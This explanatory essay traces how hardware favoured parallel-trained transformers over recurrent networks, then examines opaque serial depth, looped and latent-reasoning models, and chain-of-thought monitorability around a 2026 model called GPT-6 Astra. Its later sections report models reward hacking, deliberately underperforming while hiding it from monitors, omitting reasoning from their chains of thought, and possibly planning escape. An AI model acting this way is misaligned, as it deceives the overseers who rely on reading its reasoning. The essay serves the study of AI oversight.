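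Whether a transformer does less arithmetic than a recurrent network depends on the length of the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, says that an attention layer takes *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*², ignoring constant factors, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is how many numbers represent each token. When *d* is 512, as in the paper's standard model, an attention layer needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence, but about twice as much for a 1,000-token text.

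At each step, a recurrent network fetches its weights and applies them to a single token from each text. An H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to keep its processors busy, so a recurrent network has to train on about 300 texts in parallel. A transformer can process many tokens from the same text at once during training, so a third of one 1,000-token text is enough.

Developers can't make batches arbitrarily large. Memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip at once, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, and very large batches also stop helping the model learn. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best batch for OpenAI's largest models at the time was one to two million tokens, or 1,000 to 2,000 texts of this length. Spread over 100 H100s, that is 10 to 20 texts per GPU, enough to reach about 3 to 7 per cent of its peak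 speed. The true figure for recurrent networks is somewhat higher, because they can multiply the input tokens by their weights for all positions together, and a well-written kernel can keep a small weight matrix on the chip between steps. But the network must still run the 1,000 steps one after another, and adding more GPUs does not reduce their number.

### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model trained for 12 hours and the big model for 3.5 days. The table compares them with recurrent systems, including Google's translation system, GNMT. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches human ones. Training compute is in units of 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

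| System | English–German BLEU | Cost | English–French BLEU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 23 | 39.9 | 140 |
| Mixture of experts (recurrent) | 26.0 | 20 | 40.6 | 120 |
| GNMT, several models combined | 26.3 | 180 | 41.2 | 1,100 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

In English-to-German translation, the base transformer beat GNMT with a seventh of the training compute. In English-to-French, the base transformer scored lower than the recurrent systems, but the big transformer beat all of them with a sixth of the training compute of a single GNMT model.

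"Attention Is All You Need" estimates training operations from chip time, multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of chip. For the base model, eight GPUs running for 12 hours at 9.5 trillion operations per second each gives 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A recurrent network that left its GPUs half idle would therefore appear to need twice as many operations as it really did. The table's comparison combines differences in operations with differences in utilisation, so it can't show which of them made the recurrent systems' totals higher.

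ConvS2S, a convolutional network in the same comparison, also processes all positions in parallel. It scored 25.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation with 9.6 × 10^18 FLOPs of training compute, slightly better than GNMT with less than half the compute. The base transformer beat ConvS2S by two points with about a third of its compute. This suggests that parallel training helped, but that the transformer also had some other advantage.

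### LSTMs and transformers at equal compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as transformers with the same number of weights did, but fell behind on later ones. This is probably because an LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a state of fixed size, and information from the first token passes through 1,023 updates before it reaches the last. Attention gives a transformer direct access to any earlier token. This explanation doesn't involve chip speed. However, the comparison did not hold the amount of computation equal.

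Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the comparison at equal computation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) that each design reached for a given number of operations *C*:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

The 1.9 is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. The exponent α, which sets how fast a design improves with more computation, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as many to get within 2.5. On these curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies that ratio by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the ratio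 to about 77 at 2017 compute levels and about 350 at 2023 levels, the latter even when the LSTM is compared with a transformer that has older components.

This is a ratio of operations, so chip speed does not affect it. If it is even roughly right, the LSTM would have lost on a chip that ran both designs equally well, and by a wider margin each year as budgets grew.

The large figures are uncertain, though. The largest model in the experiment had only 29 million parameters (weights), and the 2023 figure extends the curve to a compute budget more than ten thousand times larger than any tested. The team estimated total algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, most of it from the switch to transformers, at 3,360-fold. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, that estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which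 analysed 230 published models instead of training new ones, put the transformer's advantage at only about sevenfold, although Gundlach and colleagues cite that study for a figure of 60.

The LSTM may also have had a worse recipe. The team tuned both designs' learning rates in the same way, but found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers. Following older practice, they also traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder to learn connections between distant tokens. But better recipes since 2017 don't seem to explain the transformer's lead. When the team put back older components, the transformer's exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, still far above the LSTM's.

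A newer recurrent design, xLSTM, reverses the result. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, helped develop it. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared xLSTM with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2, in 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models reached a lower loss at every compute budget, up to 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which is beyond the point where Gundlach and colleagues project a 350-fold deficit for the old LSTM. This seems to be because xLSTM's recurrent layers need less arithmetic than attention on texts of 8,192 tokens, so the same budget can train a larger model. Hochreiter's group has an interest in the outcome, and Llama 2 is a 2023 design with a compute-intensive form of attention, so a current transformer would probably do better. Still, needing about as many operations as a transformer,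 or fewer, is very different from needing 350 times as many. These xLSTM models use only cells that train in parallel, so recurrence became competitive after its designers had removed the need to process text step by step during training.

### Which recurrences can run in parallel

Some recurrences can run in parallel with no loss of accuracy. Suppose the update has the form

*h*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t−1</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub>

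where *a*<sub>t</sub> and *b*<sub>t</sub> depend on the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row give *h*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>0</sub> + (*a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>), which has the same form with new numbers. A chip can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2, tokens 3 and 4, and all the other pairs simultaneously, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round doubles the span, so a 1,000-token text takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps. This method is called a parallel scan.

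Merging updates doesn't work for the classical LSTM, because the old state goes through a squashing curve. Two squashed updates in a row don't simplify into one, so the network has to perform both. Even without the curve, merging can take too much arithmetic. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is a full *d* by *d* grid of numbers, merging two tokens takes about *d*³ multiplications. Designers therefore restrict *a*<sub>t</sub> to something compact, often a single number for each entry of the state.

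*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) is the best-known model of this kind. Earlier versions used the same *a* and *b* for every token, which made them fast but unable to store information selectively. Making these numbers depend on the token raised one model's accuracy from 18 to 97 per cent on a test that requires copying certain tokens and ignoring others. The change ruled out the shortcut that earlier models had used to train quickly, so Gu and Dao used a parallel scan designed around the GPU's memory. Their kernel loads the parameters into the fast memory on the chip, expands and updates the state there, and writes only the outputs back to slow memory. The backward pass recomputes the intermediate states because storing them would take too much space. Their implementation was up to three times faster than previous methods on an A100 GPU.

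Mamba matched a strong transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters. The largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3 per cent on a set of common-sense and reading tests, compared with 61.7 per cent for Pythia-6.9B, an older-style transformer more than twice its size. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size, because it does not store and reread keys and values for every earlier token.

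Gu and Dao's work also suggests that slow training partly caused the old recurrent networks' poor memory. A larger state holds more but takes longer to update, and models that trained in parallel could use states 10 to 100 times larger than those of traditional recurrent networks. The LSTM's high operations ratio may therefore be partly an indirect effect of hardware, and comparing finished designs cannot isolate that effect.

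The older designs needed little change. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, computes its gates from the current token and the previous state. A 2024 variant, minGRU, computes its gate from the token alone, so the update becomes linear and a scan can compute it exactly. Gu and Dao prove that the simplest case of Mamba is a gated recurrence of the same kind.

Linear updates limit what a layer can learn. A single Mamba-2 layer could not learn parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which is trivial for a network that can flip its state each time it sees a one. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, introduced a way to train nonlinear recurrences in parallel too. The method starts with a guess for all the states in the text, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around that guess,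 and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan. It then repeats these steps from the improved guess. This is Newton's method, which people normally use to find the roots of equations.

Three repetitions were enough for every network the team tried, so a 1,000-token text would take roughly 30 rounds of scanning. The method ran up to 665 times faster than a step-by-step program. In general, though, it is guaranteed to converge only after as many repetitions as there are tokens, and a recurrence that needed that many would gain nothing. The team also simplified the LSTM and GRU so that merging takes little computation: each entry of the state depends directly only on its own past (or, in the LSTM, on its own pair of values). The 7-billion-parameter models it trained are therefore close variants of the classical networks.

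| Design | Perplexity at 7B (lower is better) | HellaSwag, a common-sense test, at 7B | Parity, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 69.7% | 51% |
| Parallel LSTM | 9.16 | 62.9% | 100% |
| Parallel GRU | 9.19 | 65.8% | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 62.2% | 53% |

Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text. All four models scored between 23 and 27 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would average 25 per cent, so they were too weak to show how these designs would compare in a leading system. They do show that researchers can train nonlinear recurrent networks of this size on ordinary GPUs, which had seemed impractical for most of a decade.

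### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Recurrence has since returned to large commercial and open models, mostly in combination with attention. IBM's Granite 4.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are all hybrids. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026, then the largest model with downloadable weights, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, of which 69 are recurrent and 24 use attention. (Developers often call the recurrent layers "linear attention", because their update can also be written as a simplified form of attention.)

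The cleanest comparison is *Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that trains in parallel. They adjusted the sizes so that both models trained at about the same speed. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer tokens and the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer. Operations fell in proportion, so the utilisation ratio was about one and the transformer needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many operations. After further training, the hybrid scored 85.0 on a test of finding information in 64,000-token texts, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, though it scored 76.9 when extended with the same long-text method as Olmo 3. It did slightly worse than Olmo 3 on a few other tests, including one of coding.

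Hybrid models keep some attention layers because recurrent layers are bad at recalling exact details. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte, however long the text is, whereas a common memory-saving form of attention would store 128 megabytes per layer at 32,000 tokens. The smaller store reduces the resources needed to generate text but cannot hold everything. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers help determine what the model looks up, and the attention layers retrieve it. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

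Studies cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) find that recurrent layers process text faster than attention only when the context is about 8,000 tokens or longer. Translation systems in 2017 mostly handled single sentences, so even a well-written parallel recurrence would have offered them little speed advantage.

Hardware fit therefore seems to have had more effect on which kind of recurrence survived than on whether recurrence survived at all. The step-by-step LSTM did worse on both ratios. Recurrence returned in successors that could train in parallel, and attention stayed in use because it does something they cannot. The recurrent layers in today's large hybrids all have a parallel form, and a recurrence without one would have to be far better per operation to be worth training on a GPU cluster.

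### Could training become serial again?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that the advantage of parallel training might not last. Most important problems in scientific computing are highly serial, and deep learning might not remain an exception. A new recurrent design might work much better but have no parallel form. Training might work best with millions or billions of small sequential updates instead of hundreds of thousands of large ones. A new optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) might learn far more from each example but be hard to spread over many machines. Large batches would also have little use if models learned mainly from a few carefully chosen examples.

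Any of these changes would be bad for the owners of present clusters. Branwen estimates that a serial training run might keep a few dozen GPUs busy, or perhaps a hundred, which is at most 0.01 per cent of a million-GPU cluster. The others could serve older models, but adding them to the run would slow it down, because the chips would spend longer waiting for messages from one another. The best hardware would be a single very fast chip, such as the wafer-sized ones Cerebras makes. If such a chip took each step 50 times faster than a GPU, a run that took its owner six months would take a competitor with GPUs 25 years. By contrast, a shift towards search, in which models train on the results of exploring many possible answers, would do cluster owners little harm, since search usually parallelises well.

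Branwen puts the chance of a serial shift below 25 per cent, and the evidence suggests that recurrent designs have become less likely to cause one, because researchers keep finding parallel forms for recurrences that once looked serial. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best number of sequential updates barely grows with the computing budget. On their fit, a billion times more computation needs fewer than twice as many updates, because most of the increase goes into larger models and batches. Later work favoured training on more data than Kaplan's team recommended, so the true growth is probably faster. Neither finding rules out a new optimiser or a method based on tiny batches, and a company that has spent $100 billion on GPUs might reasonably pay for some insurance against a serial shift, as Branwen recommends.

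Parallel training also had an unplanned consequence for safety. To let all positions train at once, each layer of a standard transformer reads only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A result can therefore return to the first layer for more work only as a written token, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. This limits the serial computation the model can do per token, and so its opaque serial depth, so it has to write out long reasoning.

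## Looped and latent-reasoning models and the readability of reasoning

A transformer has to write out long reasoning, so an overseer can follow much of it by reading the text. Transformers spread partly because they train efficiently on GPUs, which means hardware favoured the design that is easier to monitor. That could change, because researchers are building models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers (latent reasoning), and some of these also suit GPUs.

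### Why long reasoning has to appear in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases much of its case for monitoring on this limit. Suppose layer 30 computes an intermediate result. At later tokens, only the layers above 30 can use it directly. Layer 1 can use it only if the model writes it as a token. Any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

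Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in the chain of thought much as people do, but nothing in the architecture prevents them from using a private code that people can't understand. Developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer rather than its chain of thought, so training puts little pressure on the reasoning to look innocent. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their own training task.

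Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model needs a chain of thought for hard enough tasks, but on easier ones it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training could remove that tendency. Even when a model needs the chain of thought, only some of its reasoning has to appear there, so it might write down the harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require long reasoning, although planning sabotage and avoiding detection probably would.

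### Measuring opaque serial depth

The argument depends on how much a model can compute between one token and the next. Counting layers measures this only roughly, because a layer can contain one operation or dozens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead use a measure from complexity theory. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which transforms one number or combines two, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path, so it counts the steps that must happen in sequence, however many run in parallel. A neural network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any amount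 of reasoning.

To get the opaque serial depth, they mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as tokens. Each readable point *u* is some function *f*<sub>u</sub> of the readable points before it, and

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(*f*<sub>u</sub>) over all readable points *u*

Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show the counting on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

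- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for 4 in total.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for 3 in total.

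The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 8,754 |
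| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds at most 20 steps.

Other designs scale very differently. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is how many numbers represent each token, and *T*<sub>cot</sub> is the number of reasoning steps the model takes before answering.

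| Design | Longest path that people can't read | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass up through the layers | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | One full pass for every unwritten reasoning step | *L* *T*<sub>cot</sub>(log *T* + log *D*) |
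| Black-box memory | Through every earlier reading and writing of the memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a latent chain of thought, the model reasons without writing tokens. In COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, the model's final list of internal numbers becomes its next input. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 reasoning steps this way, the bound would rise from about 11,700 to about 11.7 million. This assumes nobody can read the internal numbers, which may be too pessimistic if decoding tools improve. Black-box memory is a store of internal numbers that lasts between conversations, so a model can keep adding to a line of thought it never writes down.

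The figure for recurrent layers is a worst case. A parallel scan can compute a linear recurrence with a shallow circuit, in about log *T* rounds, so Mamba's opaque serial depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. This parallelism made some recurrences quick to train on GPUs, and it also limits how much hidden serial work they can do, a limit the classical LSTM does not have.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to be shallower than ordinary ones. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates depth automatically. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters out of 91 billion, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They ran the mixture-of-experts model on a much shorter text, but by the formula above that accounts for only about 130 steps of the difference.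 More likely, the model needs fewer layers because experts add capacity within each layer. This is only one comparison, and it uses a made-up model. But mixture-of-experts designs became popular because they save computation, and this result suggests the same designs would also help monitoring.

### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

These numbers depend heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. They suggest testing whether a point lets people answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training optimised that point for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a firmer rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

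Under their rule, pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images. Later training must not have added outputs that people can't understand, and the model must not have been modified to treat its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. The rule therefore excludes training that sends error signals back through a token, because that would tune the token like any other internal number. COCONUT fails the rule because its "thoughts" can be any list of numbers. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens also fails, even though these are as discrete as words.

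A chain of thought that ordinary reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still passes under Sheffield and colleagues' measure. They accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth before training starts, from the design and training plan alone. The measure therefore tracks how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, but is little help in judging whether a particular chain of thought is honest or even legible.

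They also count any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, which lowers Gemma 3 1B's depth from 4,490 to 1,954. Depths are comparable only when they are calculated the same way.

On this measure, depth has grown slowly. Across open-weight models, it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split it between model size and data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22 per cent a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly increased serial reasoning by letting models write more.

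Two models stand out from the trend. Kimi K3's recurrent layers make it unusually deep for its number of layers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's steps come from a small routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no learned weights. That routine can't hide reasoning, so they regard the model's high score as a flaw in the measure.

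### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces an output. Unlike a recurrent network, it doesn't carry a state from one token to the next, so it can still train on all the tokens of a text in parallel.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes several looped models in a September 2026 article. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released that July, has 22 layers. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1, and each token passes through all 22 layers a second time. The model therefore performs the computation of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so each token passes through 192 layers. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a block of four layers between two opening and two closing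 layers. Its developers varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose the number later. At 64 loops, each token passes through 260 layers.

Extra loops help most with problems that take several steps. Huginn's score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematical word problems and coding kept improving with more. Another 2025 study that Raschka covers found that looping hardly changes how many facts a model can store but improves its multi-step mathematics. So looping adds the kind of computation that a model would otherwise have to write out.

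Running the whole stack *k* times multiplies the opaque serial depth by *k*. Even two loops add as much depth as three or four years of the normal trend. Models with dozens of loops would be much deeper, but they may not be worth building. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Loopie, the largest looped model published by September 2026, has 20 billion parameters and loops twice, according to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

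A looped model normally stores a separate set of keys and values for each pass. Sharing one set across passes is much riskier, because an early pass on a new token can then read what the last pass computed for an old one. This lets information move from later passes back to earlier ones without going through the text, and the depth of computation grows with the number of tokens. Sharing saves memory, so hardware gives developers a reason to try it. Nanbeige's developers did, and it halved the memory used for keys and values, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate sets.

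### What looping saves on a chip

Looping reduces the memory needed to store a model's weights. Nanbeige's layers hold about 2.25 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, while 44 different layers would need 9 gigabytes. Looping saves almost no arithmetic, and Raschka points out that the stored keys and values take as much room as they would in a 44-layer model.

Repeating weights saves memory bandwidth only if the weights stay on the chip between passes. One Nanbeige layer takes up about 205 megabytes, and the H100's shared cache holds 50, so by the time the second pass begins, the chip has overwritten layer 1 and has to fetch it again. To generate one token for one user, it reads 4.5 gigabytes twice, which takes about 2.7 milliseconds, the same time as reading 44 different layers once. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would shrink each layer to about 51 megabytes,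 but the chip would still need room for the other 21 layers. To avoid the second fetch, a model would have to repeat one very small layer or run on a chip with several gigabytes of on-chip memory.

Raschka credits looping with saving storage and doesn't mention bandwidth. But a reader commenting under the essay on Astra says the Loopie paper reports that looping makes computation about 30 per cent faster for the same number of active parameters, because it uses memory bandwidth better. This claim is second-hand, and the speedup could occur without any weights staying on the chip. With half as many distinct weights, a cluster has fewer updates to calculate and exchange during training. When the model is in use, the freed memory can hold more users' texts, and the larger batches use each fetched weight more often.

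The best comparison of training compute comes from SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises. SMELT ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to compensate. It matched the looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and stored keys and values. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same loss, so the ordinary transformer's operations ratio is about 1.07 to 1.22. Both designs consist of the same matrix multiplications, so the utilisation ratio should be close to one. Present chips neither hinder looping nor give it a large advantage.

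### The full-bandwidth transformer

A token is a narrow channel for a model's thoughts. Gemma 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The final layer of the 1B model produces 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or about a thousand times as much, and a standard transformer discards them once it has chosen the token. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues developed largely at Microsoft, feeds them back in together with the token. If *e* is the list of numbers that represents the new token and *h* is the previous final state, the next input is

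(*W*<sub>H</sub> *h*) ⊙ σ(*W*<sub>G</sub> *e*)

where *W*<sub>H</sub> and *W*<sub>G</sub> are learned grids of weights, σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In effect, the token decides how much of each entry of the old state gets through. The model still writes ordinary text, but a second line of reasoning can now run alongside it.

When the model generates text, this adds two multiplications and less than 1 per cent to the work, because generation already goes one token at a time and the final state already exists. Training this way conflicts with the hardware. Each input depends on the final state for the token before it, so exact training would have to go through the text in order, as an LSTM does.

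Wang and colleagues avoid this with repeated passes. They first run the whole text through the model in parallel, as in ordinary training. Then they shift every final state one place to the right, combine it with the token there and run the whole text through again. A third pass uses the states from the second. After *k* passes, information has travelled *k* − 1 tokens through the internal states, and each pass still processes all the tokens in parallel. They used two schedules for the longest runs. In the one that needed less compute, 75 per cent of training used one pass, 22 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three, which took 1.28 times as much compute as ordinary training. Without the three-pass training, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than it had in training, but with it a model remained stable through 1,000 feedback passes.

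The largest experiments used models with 1 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, a full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens, with 1.5 times the usual compute, scored 73.1 per cent on a test of mathematical word problems. A standard transformer scored 68.4 after the same number of tokens and 70.1 after a trillion. On a coding test, the full-bandwidth model scored 48.8, while the standard transformer scored 44.9 after 400 billion tokens and 50.0 after a trillion. So the design may need fewer operations than a standard transformer to reach the same performance, even counting the extra passes, at least at this small scale.

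Before instruction tuning, the models also often wrote shorter reasoning when the feedback was on. The effect was weaker after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that reason entirely in text. Training on the model's own answers might keep the reasoning short, but Wang and colleagues have not tried it.

Sheffield and colleagues put the full-bandwidth transformer among the most concerning designs because its hidden states can form an unbroken chain through an entire text. The trained models may not use much of that capacity, though. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model's stored keys and values for four answers, averaging 420 tokens, with a few parallel passes. Three passes reproduced them to within about 1.2 per cent and gave the same most likely next token 99.88 per cent of the time. If three passes are nearly enough, the model was doing hardly any hidden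 reasoning that took hundreds of steps. Heavy reinforcement learning could teach it to do more, and the hardware penalty would be smaller there because the model already has to generate its own answers token by token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrence becomes more practical as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

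About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer similar to Huginn, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. Many safety researchers were alarmed because OpenAI had said it wanted to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitorability was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

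That statement leaves open whether Astra has a loop. Raschka thinks it highly likely that it does, but notes that additional ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. The figure of three or four loops in the essay on Astra is only a guess. Outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number either, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

If the statement is accurate, it rules out the most feared cases, such as a model that reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's depth paper, replied that it leaves open whether Astra has a setting for the number of loops, which OpenAI has kept low and could easily raise. An ordinary transformer has no such setting. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) objected to arguments from bounded depth in general. Experts on circuit complexity had told him that a bound is useful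 only if it is very low.

Estimates differ on how much a model would gain from twice as many layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an experiment on open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that a model could complete without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice as many layers would let a model complete such tasks at about six times the length. But the essay also cites an estimate that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors on a sabotage test would take six to eight times as many layers. Both figures are rough, and a repeated layer probably helps less than a new one.

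OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor, reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In OpenAI's standard tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and tries to detect behavior such as cheating on a coding task. Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote none. In most tests, the gap largely closed when the chains were equally long. The gap remained in two tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of that opinion.

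Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

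The evidence for the argument from necessity was stronger. OpenAI asked Astra to do programming work while secretly solving hard mathematics problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. Astra seems able to hide short reasoning but not long reasoning, as the serial argument predicts.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought, but it doesn't extend that claim to the whole fall in monitorability. It also found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without a chain of thought, an ability that greater depth would be expected to improve. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks the model can do this way may have become about ten times longer. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as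 deep as OpenAI's earlier models. They consider the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant cause, but that evidence is equally consistent with better training.

### Monitorability can fall without a change of architecture

Other evidence supports Pachocki's claim that architecture is not the only problem. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work from the same year in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. A larger or better-trained model can probably do more useful work in each pass, even with the same number of layers. Some of the safety that came with the transformer may therefore be temporary, because it depends on models being able to do little in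 a single pass.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found a different weakness in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The models needed their chain of thought to answer difficult medical diagnosis questions. The patient's sex strongly influenced their answers, but they almost never mentioned it. Limiting depth would not expose this kind of bias, because it doesn't need a long chain of hidden steps. A plan to escape from a company's servers is more likely to need one.

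Direct evidence about looping is scarce. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* compares the same model at different loop counts, and Ouro was the only open model family that allowed this and reasoned well enough. Results from one family may not carry over to others, let alone to a commercial model with an undisclosed design.

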